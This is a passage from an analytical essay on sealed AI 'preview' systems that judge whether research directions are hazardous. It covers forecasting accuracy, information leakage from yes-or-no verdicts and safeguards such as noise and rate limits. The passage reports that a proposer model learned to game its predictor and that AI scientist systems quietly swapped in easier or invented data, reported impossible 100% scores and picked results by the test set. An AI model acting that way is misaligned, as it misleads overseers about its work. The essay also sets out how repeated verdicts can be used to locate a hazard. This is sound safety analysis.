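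The mirror-life case is a problem for supporters of previews because human experts identified a possible catastrophe years in advance, working in the open, without using sealed machines or building a mirror organism. Supporters can reply that this case was unusually easy to reason about, because people had already named the goal and the danger followed from one property that every mirror organism would share. A preview is most valuable for research directions where nobody has yet guessed what the danger might be, and an expert committee therefore wouldn't know what to debate.

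### Predicting results instead of producing them

A sealed system could also stop before its agents run an experiment. The assessor would read a description of the experiment and predict the result, so the system would contain proposals and forecasts but no tested recipe. This would work only if language models were good at predicting results they have never seen.

In an early test called BrainBench, Luo and colleagues (2024) gave language models and neuroscientists two versions of a study's abstract, one genuine and one with the result altered, and asked which was genuine. The models were right about 81 per cent of the time on average and the experts about 63 per cent. These scores seemed encouraging, but the models only had to pick out a correct result that somebody had already written down. In a preview, that written result could be the recipe for the hazard. Although the models tested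 are now long out of date, better models don't remove this limitation.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested models on ideas described without their results, which is closer to what a preview needs. Each question gave a research goal and two competing ideas, such as two methods for getting past a chatbot's safety training, and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. Standard models did no better than guessing. After the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs of ideas and gave it a tool for searching earlier papers, it answered 77 per cent of 1,585 newer questions correctly.

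The same system scored 64.4 per cent on a harder set of 45 questions about language processing, while majority votes among five experts scored 48.9 per cent. Those scores represent 29 and 22 correct answers, so a larger sample might well show a different gap. The system also scored 63.6 per cent on ideas from 35 unpublished projects, which it can't have seen in training. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies the approach to much smaller models, using 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 benchmark leaderboards.

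The trained system had learned from thousands of experiments that people had already run. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), a newer study, uses more than 2,600 records of AI experiments, which together took over 171,000 hours of computing on high-end processors. Knowledge drawn from real results improved the models' ranking of untried changes in the same setting by 0.27, on a correlation scale where 1 means perfect agreement, and could help more than switching to another model or having the model reason for longer. For an unfamiliar hazard, a preview would have few such records, and nobody would want to run dangerous experiments to create more.

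Even when a model is given the complete experiment, its prediction can be a poor substitute for running it. *MLE-World* (2026) uses a model to predict what a machine-learning program will output before anyone runs it. Having the model also fill in structured fields raised its agreement with the real output from 59.4 to 62.8 per cent. In a digital field like this one, a sealed system could run the program instead.

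Forecasts in the physical sciences are harder to replace with experiments, and they have scored much lower in tests. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 405 questions drawn from physics, biology and chemistry papers published after March 2025, with web search turned off so that the models couldn't look up the answers. The models scored between 14 and 26 per cent, and human experts scored about 20 per cent. These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because many questions asked for a number or a written answer instead of a choice between two options. Stronger models have appeared since.

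For a preview, the more important finding is that the models' feasibility ratings did not show when to trust their forecasts. Both the experts and the models rated how feasible it was to answer each question without doing the experiment. The experts were right about 5 per cent of the time on questions they rated impossible and about 80 per cent on those they rated most feasible. The models were right about 20 per cent of the time whatever rating they gave, so an assessor like this would report "clear" just as confidently when it was guessing.

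Sehwag and colleagues found that the models also did better on questions that experts rated as feasible. A partial fix may therefore be for a council to show experts the proposed questions, without any results, and ask them to mark the ones that a sealed system could settle by prediction. But a hazard that surprises everyone would probably come from a question that experts consider impossible to answer, and forecasts are least useful for those questions.

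Predictions also get worse when a system searches for results that the predictor rates highly. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose changes to how other language models are built. Testing every proposal would have taken far too much computation (they estimate more than 1.1 million hours of processor time for one typical setup), so a second model used a small set of real results to predict how much each change would help, and the training rewarded the proposer for high predictions.

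When the set of real results stayed fixed, the predictor's accuracy at choosing the better of two proposals fell from 72 per cent early in training to 37 per cent at the end, which is worse than chance. The proposer had learned to produce ideas that the predictor overrated. In one case, a change predicted to help did substantial harm. When the researchers periodically ran some of the new proposals and gave the results to the predictor, its accuracy was still 61 per cent at the end.

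That solution is a problem for a preview. Lin and colleagues had to run the proposals that the predictor rated most highly. When they ran randomly chosen proposals instead, the average improvement on one group of models was more than a third smaller. Agents looking for hazards would probably drift in the same way. Applying the equivalent correction would mean running the experiments that look most dangerous, which prediction was supposed to avoid.

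Supporters could limit the problem by using the assessor only to screen a modest number of ideas, without training the agents on its ratings. Picking the highest-rated ideas from a long list would still favour the ones it overrates, but this should distort the results less than training would.

### Results that only a full run reveals

Some forecasts may never become reliable, however good the models get. The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram argues in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find out their outcome with much less computation than running them takes.

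His best-known example is Rule 30, which starts with one black cell in a row of white cells and adds new rows underneath. Each new cell's colour depends on the three nearest cells in the row above. If the middle and right cells are both white, the new cell copies the left one. Otherwise it takes the opposite colour to the left one. The column below the starting cell looks random, and nobody has found a way to get the colour of its millionth cell without working through the rows. Rule 90, which makes a new cell black when exactly one of its upper-left and upper-right neighbours is black, is about as simple. But it produces nested triangles, and a formula gives the colour of any cell directly.

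If a dangerous result is like the millionth cell of Rule 30, the agents must produce it to know that it is there, and the relocation objection applies in full. But irreducibility concerns the exact course of a process, and a council usually asks a much coarser question. Nobody could trace every collision between nitrogen nuclei in a fireball, but Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could get their answer from the energy budget. Wolfram accepts that irreducible systems contain pockets where shortcuts exist. There is also no proof that Rule 30 is irreducible, let alone that a particular field of chemistry is, so a critic can't just assume that a direction is irreducible and conclude that no safe verdict is possible.

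Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Henry Rice later extended this to every non-trivial question about what programs compute. No assessor can therefore correctly sort all possible programs into harmful and harmless. People can still settle the question for particular programs, and engineers do prove that some are safe, usually by writing them in a form that makes the proof manageable. A council might get a sound "clear" for a direction restricted to such programs, but not for software in general.

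An outbreak dies out if each infected person infects fewer than one other person on average, so we can predict its end without predicting who will infect whom. But whether a particular genetic change would push that average above one may depend on details of the virus and its hosts that no current model captures. If only a physical experiment could settle this, the system would have to make the organism before it could report "hazard".

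## How much a bare verdict gives away

The council has to hear the sealed system's verdict, and other people may hear it too. How much an outsider can learn from that one word depends on the question it answers. The word "hazard" would help hardly anyone if the question were "Is nuclear physics dangerous?", but it would confirm the whole idea if the question were the one about a battery and a sheet of glass.

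A "hazard" verdict reveals where to look. In the decision model, each suspicious direction has a 2 per cent chance of containing a hazard, so a hostile group that couldn't tell the directions apart would have to explore about 50 of them for every hazard it found. With the model's error rates, roughly one "hazard" verdict in six is correct. If the council published its verdicts, the group could explore only the directions judged hazardous, about six for every hazard it found.

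A "hazard" verdict could be enough to make a search worthwhile. Suppose exploring a direction takes a group 10 units of effort and a weapon is worth 100 units to it (both numbers are invented). At a 2 per cent chance of success, the expected gain is 2 units, less than the effort required, so the group doesn't search. After the verdict, the chance is about 16 per cent and the expected gain is about 16 units, so the group goes ahead, even though nobody has given it a method.

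The group also learns from the verdict that a dangerous result is achievable, but not how to achieve it. This matters most when a search is long and discouraging, because people who know an answer exists have a reason to keep going after they fail.

### Ted Taylor's simple bomb

In the best-known example, Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that one method of building a bomb was "so simple that I just don't want to describe it". McPhee printed the remark in *The Curve of Binding Energy* (1974). Nielsen says Taylor's comments prompted at least two people, the Princeton student John Aristotle Phillips and Peter Zimmermann, to produce plausible designs for home-made nuclear weapons.

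Phillips's account supports part of this. He read McPhee's book for a seminar on arms control and decided to test Taylor's general argument that anyone could design a crude bomb from public information. In his memoir, he says he wanted to show the government that plutonium needed stronger safeguards. But nothing suggests that he found the particular design Taylor had in mind. Calling his design "plausible" may also be generous. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who supervised the paper and gave it an A, later wrote that the sketch was too rough for anyone to ask meaningfully whether the bomb would explode. He was frightened instead by how quickly a 20-year-old had collected the information.

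Phillips also had more than a bare verdict to start from. According to *Bombs in Gilead?*, a review in Time, McPhee's book argued that one fairly skilled technician could make a bomb from stolen nuclear material with easily obtainable equipment and information. Besides the book, Phillips had declassified reports and what he learned by telephoning companies under false pretences. His case shows that a credible expert's claim can start a search, but not how far a single word would have taken him.

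After newspapers reported on the paper, someone from the Pakistani embassy tried to buy the design, and Phillips went to the FBI. Lange's account in *Rally 'Round the Cannon* adds that he politely refused to hand it over. The buyer only needed to know that the design existed and who had it. A published "hazard" verdict would likewise point thieves to the preview facility, unless they knew that the operators had already destroyed the records.

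But Taylor had a good reason to speak publicly. According to the profile *Theodore B. Taylor*, he spent a year inside the government pressing for strict safeguards on nuclear material, and went public in 1966 after officials ignored him. A council that keeps its verdicts secret to avoid inspiring anyone risks having them ignored too.

### What the world learned in 1945

After the war, several scientists argued that the most important secret of the atomic bomb was that it worked. One was Selig Hecht, a biophysicist who had no access to classified material when he wrote *Explaining the Atom* (1947). In a passage transcribed by the blogger sovay (2024), Hecht says that if there ever was a secret, the United States gave it away with the first test in July 1945. Until then, the scientists on the Manhattan Project had feared, and some had hoped, that a quirk of nature would make a chain reaction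 impossible. After the test, any country starting a project knew that no such quirk would stop it.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener makes the same argument in *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy* by comparing science to codebreaking. He thinks the most important thing a codebreaker can know is that the message isn't gibberish, and that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is likewise already "some fifty per cent of his way" to finding it. He expected that once scientists knew a bomb was possible, capable groups anywhere could build one within a few years.

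The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, which fits Wiener's prediction but doesn't establish how much it helped to know that a bomb was possible. The historian Steven Shapin recounts in *Loose Talk* (2021) that the spy Klaus Fuchs had given the Soviets a wealth of design information, and that Soviet scientists avidly read the official American history of the project. Stalin probably knew about the bomb before Hiroshima. This case therefore can't test Wiener's figure of 50 per cent, which is a guess.

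Shapin does give a reason to think that knowing a fission weapon was possible mattered to the people who decide what to fund. Many Allied and German scientists had believed that such a weapon was impossible, or would take too many resources to develop in wartime, and the American government wasn't easily persuaded either. A successful test removed that doubt for every other government. A "hazard" verdict could remove some of the same kind of doubt about a research direction, if people trusted the system that issued it.

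Others thought the real barrier was skill or material. Winston Churchill told the House of Commons in November 1945 that the Americans should keep secret their practical production methods, which had cost an enormous amount to develop. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed controlling nuclear material instead of ideas. Shapin connects this dispute to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who distinguished knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something, and held that nobody can derive the second from the first.

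Hecht and Wiener both replied that competent engineers elsewhere would soon acquire the skill. They seem to have been right about large states. The shortage of fissile material is still a barrier for small groups, and Nielsen suggested in his 2025 talk that this shortage is "perhaps" why nobody has built the home-made designs.

A "hazard" verdict therefore helps an attacker most when the main thing they lack is the knowledge that something is possible. An attacker who learned that a widely used program had a serious flaw would need only time and skill to look for it, but one who learned that a new kind of bomb was possible would still need the material to build it.

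### Checking guesses against an insider

A single verdict on a broad question reveals little, but several verdicts together can reveal much more because an outsider can use them to check guesses.

Officials faced this problem soon after World War II. In *A tale of openness and secrecy*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) describes how nine University of Pennsylvania scientists, none of whom had worked on the Manhattan Project, used public sources in the autumn of 1945 to try to work out how the atomic bomb was made. They compiled their seminar notes into a book, and one chapter described a simplified version of a design idea that was still classified. When they agreed to send the manuscript to the War Department, officials had to decide how to object without confirming that the guess was right.

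Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, and a colleague advised that the government could ask the authors to omit the whole subject of how a bomb is assembled, but could hardly be more specific "without loss of security". Bradbury preferred to make no comment. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, insisted that the section be removed, and the authors agreed. The book appeared in late 1948, and the chapter ended abruptly before any specifics of bomb design.

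William Parsons, a naval officer who had helped develop the bomb, suspected that the Pennsylvania physicists could mix with former Los Alamos scientists, drop hints and learn from the reactions which of their guesses were correct. He called this "a most effective and unfair form of spying". The physicists would supply the details themselves and need only a yes or no from the insiders.

A preview system would answer yes or no by design. Suppose a research direction has 1,024 sub-directions, exactly one of which hides a hazard. The questioner divides them into two groups of 512 and asks whether the hazard is in the first. If the answer is "clear", it must be in the second. She then divides the remaining group in half and asks again. After n reliable answers,

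remaining sub-directions = 1,024 ÷ 2ⁿ

Three answers leave 128 possible locations, five leave 32 and ten leave only one, even though each answer is a single word.

### From yes-or-no answers to a full solution

Computer scientists use a similar procedure, called a search-to-decision reduction, to find a solution using a device that only decides whether one exists. Suppose a machine reports only whether any school timetable can satisfy a list of rules. If the answer is yes, the user adds a rule that mathematics must be at nine on Monday and asks again. If the answer is still yes, she keeps that rule. Otherwise, she tries another time. Once she has placed every lesson this way, she has a complete timetable, although the machine gave only yes-or-no answers.

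How much a yes-or-no answer reveals depends on the question. The primality test described earlier can show that a number has factors without revealing them, no matter how often someone runs it. But suppose a machine could quickly and reliably answer "Does this number have a factor between 2 and k?" for any k. Someone could then find the smallest factor of a 300-digit number with about 500 questions, by halving the range each time. Nobody knows how to build such a machine.

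Several conditions have to hold for this to work on a preview:

- The system must accept narrower versions of a question it has already answered.
- The questioner must be able to describe the possibilities well enough to divide them up.
- The answers must be reliable, or the questioner must be able to correct the errors.
- She must be able to ask enough questions.

The condition that the questioner must be able to describe the possibilities protects previews most. Ten answers can identify a sub-direction, but they don't give a recipe. To get one, the questioner would have to include possible pieces of it in her questions, as the timetable's user did with lessons. If a recipe had 100 steps with eight known options for each, about 300 answers could specify it completely. But if nobody has thought of the dangerous step, it won't be among the options, and questions about known options won't reveal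 it.

Errors in the verdicts do less to limit what someone can learn from them. If each answer is right 90 per cent of the time, all ten are right only about 35 per cent of the time. But asking every question three times and taking the majority raises this to about 75 per cent, as long as the errors are independent. Repetition wouldn't correct a mistake that the system made every time because its simulation left something out.

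### Limiting questions and delaying answers

Limiting the number of questions, as Drexler suggests with the rate limits among his tools for structured transparency, would tell an attacker less but also make the verdicts less useful to the council. A limit of three questions would leave an attacker with 128 sub-directions to search. To be sure of not funding the dangerous one, the council would have to abandon all 128, including 127 harmless ones. With ten questions, the council could identify the dangerous sub-direction and abandon only that one, but so could anyone else who saw the answers.

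Limiting how many questions each user can ask isn't enough, because several councils, or several organisations set up by one attacker, could pool their answers. The operators would have to count all questions about a subject together, including those sent to other preview systems. They would need a shared register to do this, and the register would itself list the directions that experts find suspicious.

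Delay would slow down a questioner who needs each answer before choosing the next question. If the system released one answer a year, the search through 1,024 sub-directions would take ten years. But she could get around this by giving each sub-direction a ten-digit binary number and submitting ten questions at once, each about whether the hazard is among the sub-directions with a 1 in a particular position. The answers would arrive together and give her the hazard's number. Operators would therefore have to limit the number of questions as well as delay the answers.

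The usefulness of delay also depends on how long the secret needs to last. Wiener points out that battlefield information may be obsolete within an hour or two, while the plan of a campaign needs protection for much longer. If engineers are about to replace a vulnerable program, keeping a verdict secret for a few months may be enough. If the hazard is a weapon with no defence, no delay would be long enough, and researchers elsewhere could enter the field during the delay without being warned.

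### Adding noise

Operators could also make the verdicts deliberately less informative. Suppose the assessor is always right, but the system reverses one verdict in four at random before releasing it. When the council sees "hazard", the chance that the direction is really dangerous is

(0.02 × 0.75) ÷ (0.02 × 0.75 + 0.98 × 0.25)

which is about 6 per cent. The hostile group would now expect to gain about 6 units for its 10 units of effort, so it would stay away. But the council has lost its warning too. A "clear" verdict would still leave about a 0.7 per cent chance of a hazard. With a loss of 200, even that is too much risk for a benefit of 1, so the council should abandon the direction whichever verdict it gets.

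There are less wasteful ways to add uncertainty. The system could keep every true "hazard" verdict and change a quarter of the "clear" verdicts to "hazard", which would hide the real warnings among decoys. Wiener describes the equivalent trick in cryptography, mixing meaningless messages with real ones so that codebreakers waste time on the meaningless ones. The system could also give one verdict for a batch of directions, with "hazard" meaning that at least one of them is dangerous.

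The table compares these options using the decision model's values for benefits, losses and leaks, but with a perfect assessor. It assumes that hazards occur independently and that the council drops everything marked "hazard" and pursues everything marked "clear". Abstention is worth 0.

| What the system releases | Chance of a hazard after "hazard" | Chance of a hazard after "clear" | Value per direction |
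|---|---|---|---|
| Exact verdicts | 100% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Verdicts reversed one time in four | 5.8% | 0.7% | −0.33 |
| A quarter of "clear" verdicts changed to "hazard" | 7.5% | 0% | 0.66 |
| One verdict for each batch of 20 | 6.0% | 0% | 0.59 |

Decoys and batches both conceal the location about as well as random reversals, and the council never pursues a hazard by mistake. But decoys would stop a quarter of harmless research, and batches would stop nearly a third. The scientists who lost their funding would have good reason to complain, since nobody could tell them whether the system had found a danger or picked their project as a decoy.

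These defences also fail if people can repeat a question. If the system decides at random whether to reverse its verdict each time it is asked, every "hazard" answer triples the odds that the danger is real. Someone who keeps asking until she has five more "hazard" answers than "clear" ones raises the chance of danger, as she should estimate it, from 2 per cent to about 83 per cent. The system therefore has to choose the noise once for each direction and repeat the same answer, even when the question is rephrased. Batches have a similar weakness, because someone can identify a direction that appears in several of them by comparing their verdicts.

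An attacker who values the weapon more may not be deterred. If the weapon were worth 200 units to the hostile group instead of 100, a 6 per cent chance would justify the search, and the council would have given up the harmless research without stopping the group.

### Secrecy, silence and refusal

The council could instead keep exact verdicts secret, which would preserve their full value for its own decisions. But its funding choices would still reveal the verdicts unless it also dropped some harmless directions, which amounts to using decoys again.

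A secret is also hard to use in public. Shapin gives the example of Venona, an American programme that decrypted Soviet intelligence messages. Its evidence could have been central to the spying case against Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, but prosecutors couldn't present it in court without revealing the programme. A council with a secret "hazard" verdict would have similar trouble defending its decision to a minister, a court or the researchers it had turned down.

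If a council announced every "clear" verdict but said nothing after a "hazard", observers could easily infer the hazard from its silence. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov made a similar inference in 1942, after American physicists had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission during the Second World War. He noticed that the papers had disappeared from the journals, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

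Refusing to answer causes the same problem if the system refuses only when it finds something dangerous. The Atomic Energy Commission, which took over American nuclear work in 1947, generally replied "no comment" to private speculation about bombs. Wellerstein explains that objecting to a passage would have drawn attention to it, and a failed attempt to censor it would have confirmed what had been only a guess. But "no comment" protects a secret only if officials also say it about wrong guesses. If they freely corrected those, a refusal would suggest that the guess was right.

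For a preview, this means deciding before the agents start work whether to release a verdict, or at least deciding by a rule that doesn't depend on what they find. People could also infer the result without hearing it if runs that found hazards took longer, or if guards appeared outside the building afterwards. To prevent this, the operators could release every verdict on a fixed date and guard every run equally. That would be expensive, since most of the guards would be protecting runs that had found no hazard.

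### Warheads and DNA orders

Two existing systems release an answer while hiding the material behind it. Nielsen mentions both kinds of technology as promising ways to monitor dangers without giving too much power to whoever does the monitoring, though he thinks nobody yet understands how to do this in general.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, a 2014 paper by Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston, proposes a way for inspectors to use this idea to verify that a country is dismantling real nuclear warheads. The inspectors need to know that an object is a genuine warhead, but the country won't let them learn its design.

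In one design for inspecting warheads, neutrons pass through the object and detectors behind it count how many arrive at each point. The raw counts would form a picture of the warhead, so the host country secretly loads each detector with a starting count that cancels the picture out. Suppose a genuine warhead would let 300 neutrons reach a certain detector and the agreed total is 1,000. The host then starts that detector at 700. If the object is genuine, every detector ends at about 1,000 and the inspectors see a blank image. If the object instead lets 400 neutrons through to that detector, it ends at 1,100 and the inspectors see the difference.

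The host could cheat by choosing starting counts that suit a fake. To prevent this, the inspectors test the object alongside a trusted reference warhead and choose at random which set of loaded detectors to use with each. Counts that conceal a fake would produce a visible error if used with the reference. A cheating host has at most about an even chance of escaping detection in each round, or about one in a thousand over ten independent rounds. Later laboratory tests used ordinary metal blocks instead of warheads.

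SecureDNA, which Kevin Esvelt helped found, uses cryptography to screen DNA orders. An order may contain a valuable design that the customer wants to keep private, and the list of dangerous sequences could guide an attacker. The system divides each order into short fragments and encrypts them with a secret key, which is split among several servers so that none holds all of it. It then compares the results with a list of hazards encrypted in the same way. The manufacturer learns whether there is a match without SecureDNA seeing the order or the customer seeing the list.

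Someone could still submit guesses to learn what is on the list, so operators have to watch for unusual patterns of questions here too. But a match only confirms that a sequence the customer already had is on the list.

Both systems work because they have a known reference for comparison. The inspectors have a trusted warhead, and SecureDNA has a list of hazards and predicted variants that biologists compiled beforehand. A preview could use SecureDNA's method to check whether its agents had rediscovered something on such a list. But the most valuable previews would look for dangers that nobody has listed, so they would have no reference to compare against.

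A zero-knowledge proof would also protect a preview less than the name suggests. In warhead inspection, such a proof teaches the inspectors nothing beyond the answer, and the answer "this is a real warhead" doesn't help anyone build one. In a preview, even a perfect zero-knowledge proof would reveal that the direction contains a hazard, and knowing that might send someone to look for it.

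## Whether an unexplained verdict can be trusted

Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in 1954, shows how badly a calculation can fail when it leaves something out. The test produced 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 because its designers had wrongly dismissed lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the fuel. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, fallout spread over 7,000 square miles. It reached inhabited Pacific islands, where about 665 residents received excessive doses of radiation.

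A sealed system could make the same kind of mistake. A computer program given only the designers' list of reactions would have predicted about 6 megatons every time, because the list left out the lithium-7 reaction. The designers learned of their mistake from the explosion, but a preview that only runs simulations has no physical test to reveal such an error. Secrecy also prevents outside colleagues from reading the calculation and asking why it ignores most of the lithium. AI agents might ask that question themselves, but they learn physics from the same literature as everyone else, so they may overlook the same things.

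*Castle Bravo: Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), the official history, disputes the story that the yield took everyone by surprise. Eleven days before the test, the designers sent the task force a best estimate and an upper limit, which they thought could be as high as 15 megatons. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had already planned aircraft distances and other safety measures around an even larger explosion. Kunkle and Ristvet think his caution may have prevented deaths.

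Ogle could add a safety margin because he knew how uncertain the estimate was. A council that is told only "clear" can't do this, because the verdict could mean that a field is certainly harmless or that it is probably harmless but might be catastrophic. Designers could base the verdict on the assessor's upper estimate of harm instead of its best estimate, but this would cause more false alarms.

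A correct prediction of the yield would not have protected the islanders. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that fallout would have reached them even at the expected yield, because a 7-megaton test in the same series produced a cloud of similar size. As with the atmosphere calculation, a preview could have been correct on a narrow question and given no warning of the harm that followed.

### How well AI agents do research unsupervised

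How often a preview would be wrong depends partly on how well AI agents do research when nobody steers them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* tested this by giving agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asking those papers' authors to grade the results as conference reviewers. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra processor time. The agents did all the engineering, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

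One agent tried a few ways to detect a problem from a model's internal signals, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". A sealed system could give a false "clear" in the same way, by finding nothing in a short search and reporting that there was nothing to find. The other agent planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

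AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same weaknesses while the agents were still working. The agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents responded mostly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Someone reading a paper can see its caveats and discount the conclusion, but a one-word verdict has no room for them. A preview would need a rule for reporting serious doubts inside the system as "hazard" or as a third answer such as "undecided".

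This evidence is thin because it comes from two questions and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. A repeat of one experiment with a different model and different software produced much the same failures, though stronger models have appeared since. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents fixed nearly all the errors they encountered.

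Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for four faults in two AI scientist systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of Sakana's AI Scientist. They invented a problem so that it would not be in either system's training data. In this problem, a hidden rule accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes.

They first checked whether the systems chose suitable datasets for testing their methods. When Agent Laboratory made a choice, it picked the first four datasets on the list 82 per cent of the time, however the list was ordered. AI Scientist v2 chose from the easiest group of datasets 47 per cent of the time when it could see the best earlier scores, compared with 18 per cent when it couldn't.

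The second fault was training on the test data. Neither system did this, but both sometimes replaced the supplied data with a smaller or invented set and didn't disclose it in the paper. Luo and colleagues had added random errors that limited any honest score on the full data to about 70 or 80 per cent, but AI Scientist v2 reported 100 per cent in three of its twenty runs. They found no sign of the third fault, deliberately reporting only the flattering measures of success, though the systems' choice of measures often depended on the order in which the prompt listed them.

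Both systems had the fourth fault, choosing results because they looked good on the final test. The researchers took sets of five finished experiments and reversed their test scores, so that the experiment with the worst results in training now had the best test score. AI Scientist v2 had never picked that experiment before the change, but picked it 49 per cent of the time afterwards.

In a preview, agents that quietly replaced a demanding set of simulations with an easier one could miss a hazard, and the council would receive the same "clear" as after a full search. Luo and colleagues also measured how much an auditor needs to see to catch such faults. They gave another AI model a collection of projects, half of which contained a given fault. It judged 51 per cent correctly from the paper alone, about the rate expected by chance, and 74 per cent when it also had the logs and code. A council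 would see much less than a paper, so any useful audit has to happen inside the seal.

Even openly published AI research rarely includes enough material to check it properly. Ding and colleagues examined 24 working research systems and found that 83 per cent had released their code. Only 38 per cent had released the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run, and the same share reported any method of checking that a result was new. Ding and colleagues treat these percentages as rough because their coders often disagreed about some of the categories. A preview would deliberately withhold the records needed to reproduce a run.

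### Why mathematics is the favourable case

The evidence from mathematics is much more encouraging. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many include proofs that the Lean proof assistant can check, and OpenAI cautioned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

Ding and colleagues call formal theorem proving the purest case of built-in verification, because nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof. In a preview, engineers could inspect the checking program before sealing the system, then rely on that program's answer without reading the proof.

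Someone still has to read the formal statement, though not the proof, to confirm that it means what the council thinks it means. For example, a proof that no message of up to 100 characters can crash a program doesn't rule out a crash from a message of 101 characters. Reading a theorem that establishes that something is safe should do little harm, but a theorem that establishes a hazard may itself reveal what is possible.

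Most fields don't have a formal definition of danger. To prove that a virus is harmless, researchers would have to describe the virus and its hosts mathematically, and the proof would apply only to that description. A proof checker could have accepted a derivation of the 6 megatons predicted for Castle Bravo, because the mistake was in an assumption and every later step could have followed from it.

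### Allowing for a flawed argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a way to allow for mistakes of this sort. When an expert calculates the chance of a catastrophe, the result is really the chance of a catastrophe if the expert's argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

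The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a sealed system reports a one-in-a-billion chance of a hazard, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its reasoning is flawed, and the chance of a hazard given flawed reasoning is 1 per cent. The second half of the formula is then 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the reported figure. If the system had reported one in a trillion instead, the total would barely change. Ord and colleagues use one in a thousand for both unknown values in their example and get just over one in a million.

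They use several kinds of record to estimate how often arguments fail. One statistical study suggested that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Serious flaws must be more common than that, since many never lead to a retraction. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, make dosing errors in about 1 to 2 per cent of cases.

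Ord and colleagues also divide an argument into a theory, a model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. All three have to be good enough, so

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct)

If the theory, the model and the calculation are each 99 per cent likely to be right, the whole argument has about a 3 per cent chance of failing. AI agents could probably reduce calculation errors a good deal by repeating the work in different ways. That would not have helped with Castle Bravo, the 1954 nuclear test that was far more powerful than predicted. The error there is better described as a failure of the model, which left out a reaction.

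The formula limits how much a "clear" can reassure the council. In the decision model, a direction has a 2 per cent chance of containing a hazard before anyone looks. If the system's reasoning is flawed, its answer may be uninformative, which leaves the chance at 2 per cent. The remaining risk is therefore at least 2 per cent multiplied by the chance of a flaw, even if the system claims to be certain. With a benefit of 1 and a loss of 200, the council can accept up to about a one in four chance of a flaw. With a loss of 20,000, it can accept only about one in 400, which is within the range that the retraction study suggests for published papers.

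*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses a much more extreme estimate, of the chance that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a dangerous black hole. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that such a figure is wrong is far larger than the figure itself. Outsiders could read the collider's safety reports and look for flaws, as Ord and colleagues did, but they couldn't check a sealed verdict this way.

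Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a flawed argument can overstate a danger as easily as understate it, but they point out that when the reported chance is almost zero, nearly any other value is higher. The same reasoning applies in reverse when a system reports a hazard with 99.99 per cent certainty, so allowing for mistakes should then make the council less sure.

A more serious worry is that no argument is free of doubt, so a large enough imagined disaster could justify stopping anything. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which argues that people should take even unlikely disasters seriously if they would be large enough, replies to a similar objection by noting that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That reply doesn't help a council whose system reports a probability of one in a billion. Ord and colleagues offer a better answer by suggesting a second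 argument that doesn't depend on the first. The remaining doubt then shrinks to the chance that both are wrong.

### Checks that a sealed system allows

Several checks can make a verdict more trustworthy, but some of them require a person to see what the preview was supposed to hide.

| Check | Who may see a new dangerous finding | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Planted known hazards | Nobody | Dangers unlike the planted ones |
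| Independent systems | Nobody, but more machines hold it | Mistakes that the systems share |
| An AI auditor inside the seal | Nobody | Faults that the auditor shares or overlooks |
| People who read "clear" runs | The reviewers, in rare cases | Harmless fields marked "hazard" |
| People who read "hazard" runs | The reviewers, whenever the verdict is right | Hazards marked "clear" |
| Machine-checked proofs | Nobody, if the statement is harmless | False assumptions |

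Operators could start by planting research directions already known to be dangerous or harmless among the real questions and counting the system's mistakes. This exposes nobody to anything new, because the people who compile the list already know what is on it. In the decision model, a preview has to detect at least about 78 per cent of hazards to be better than abstention. A system that detected exactly that share would catch 13 planted hazards in a row only about 4 per cent of the time, so such a run would be fairly good evidence that a system does better. Operators would need about 3,000 planted hazards to show in the same way that it detects 99.9 per cent, and no list of known catastrophic discoveries is that long.

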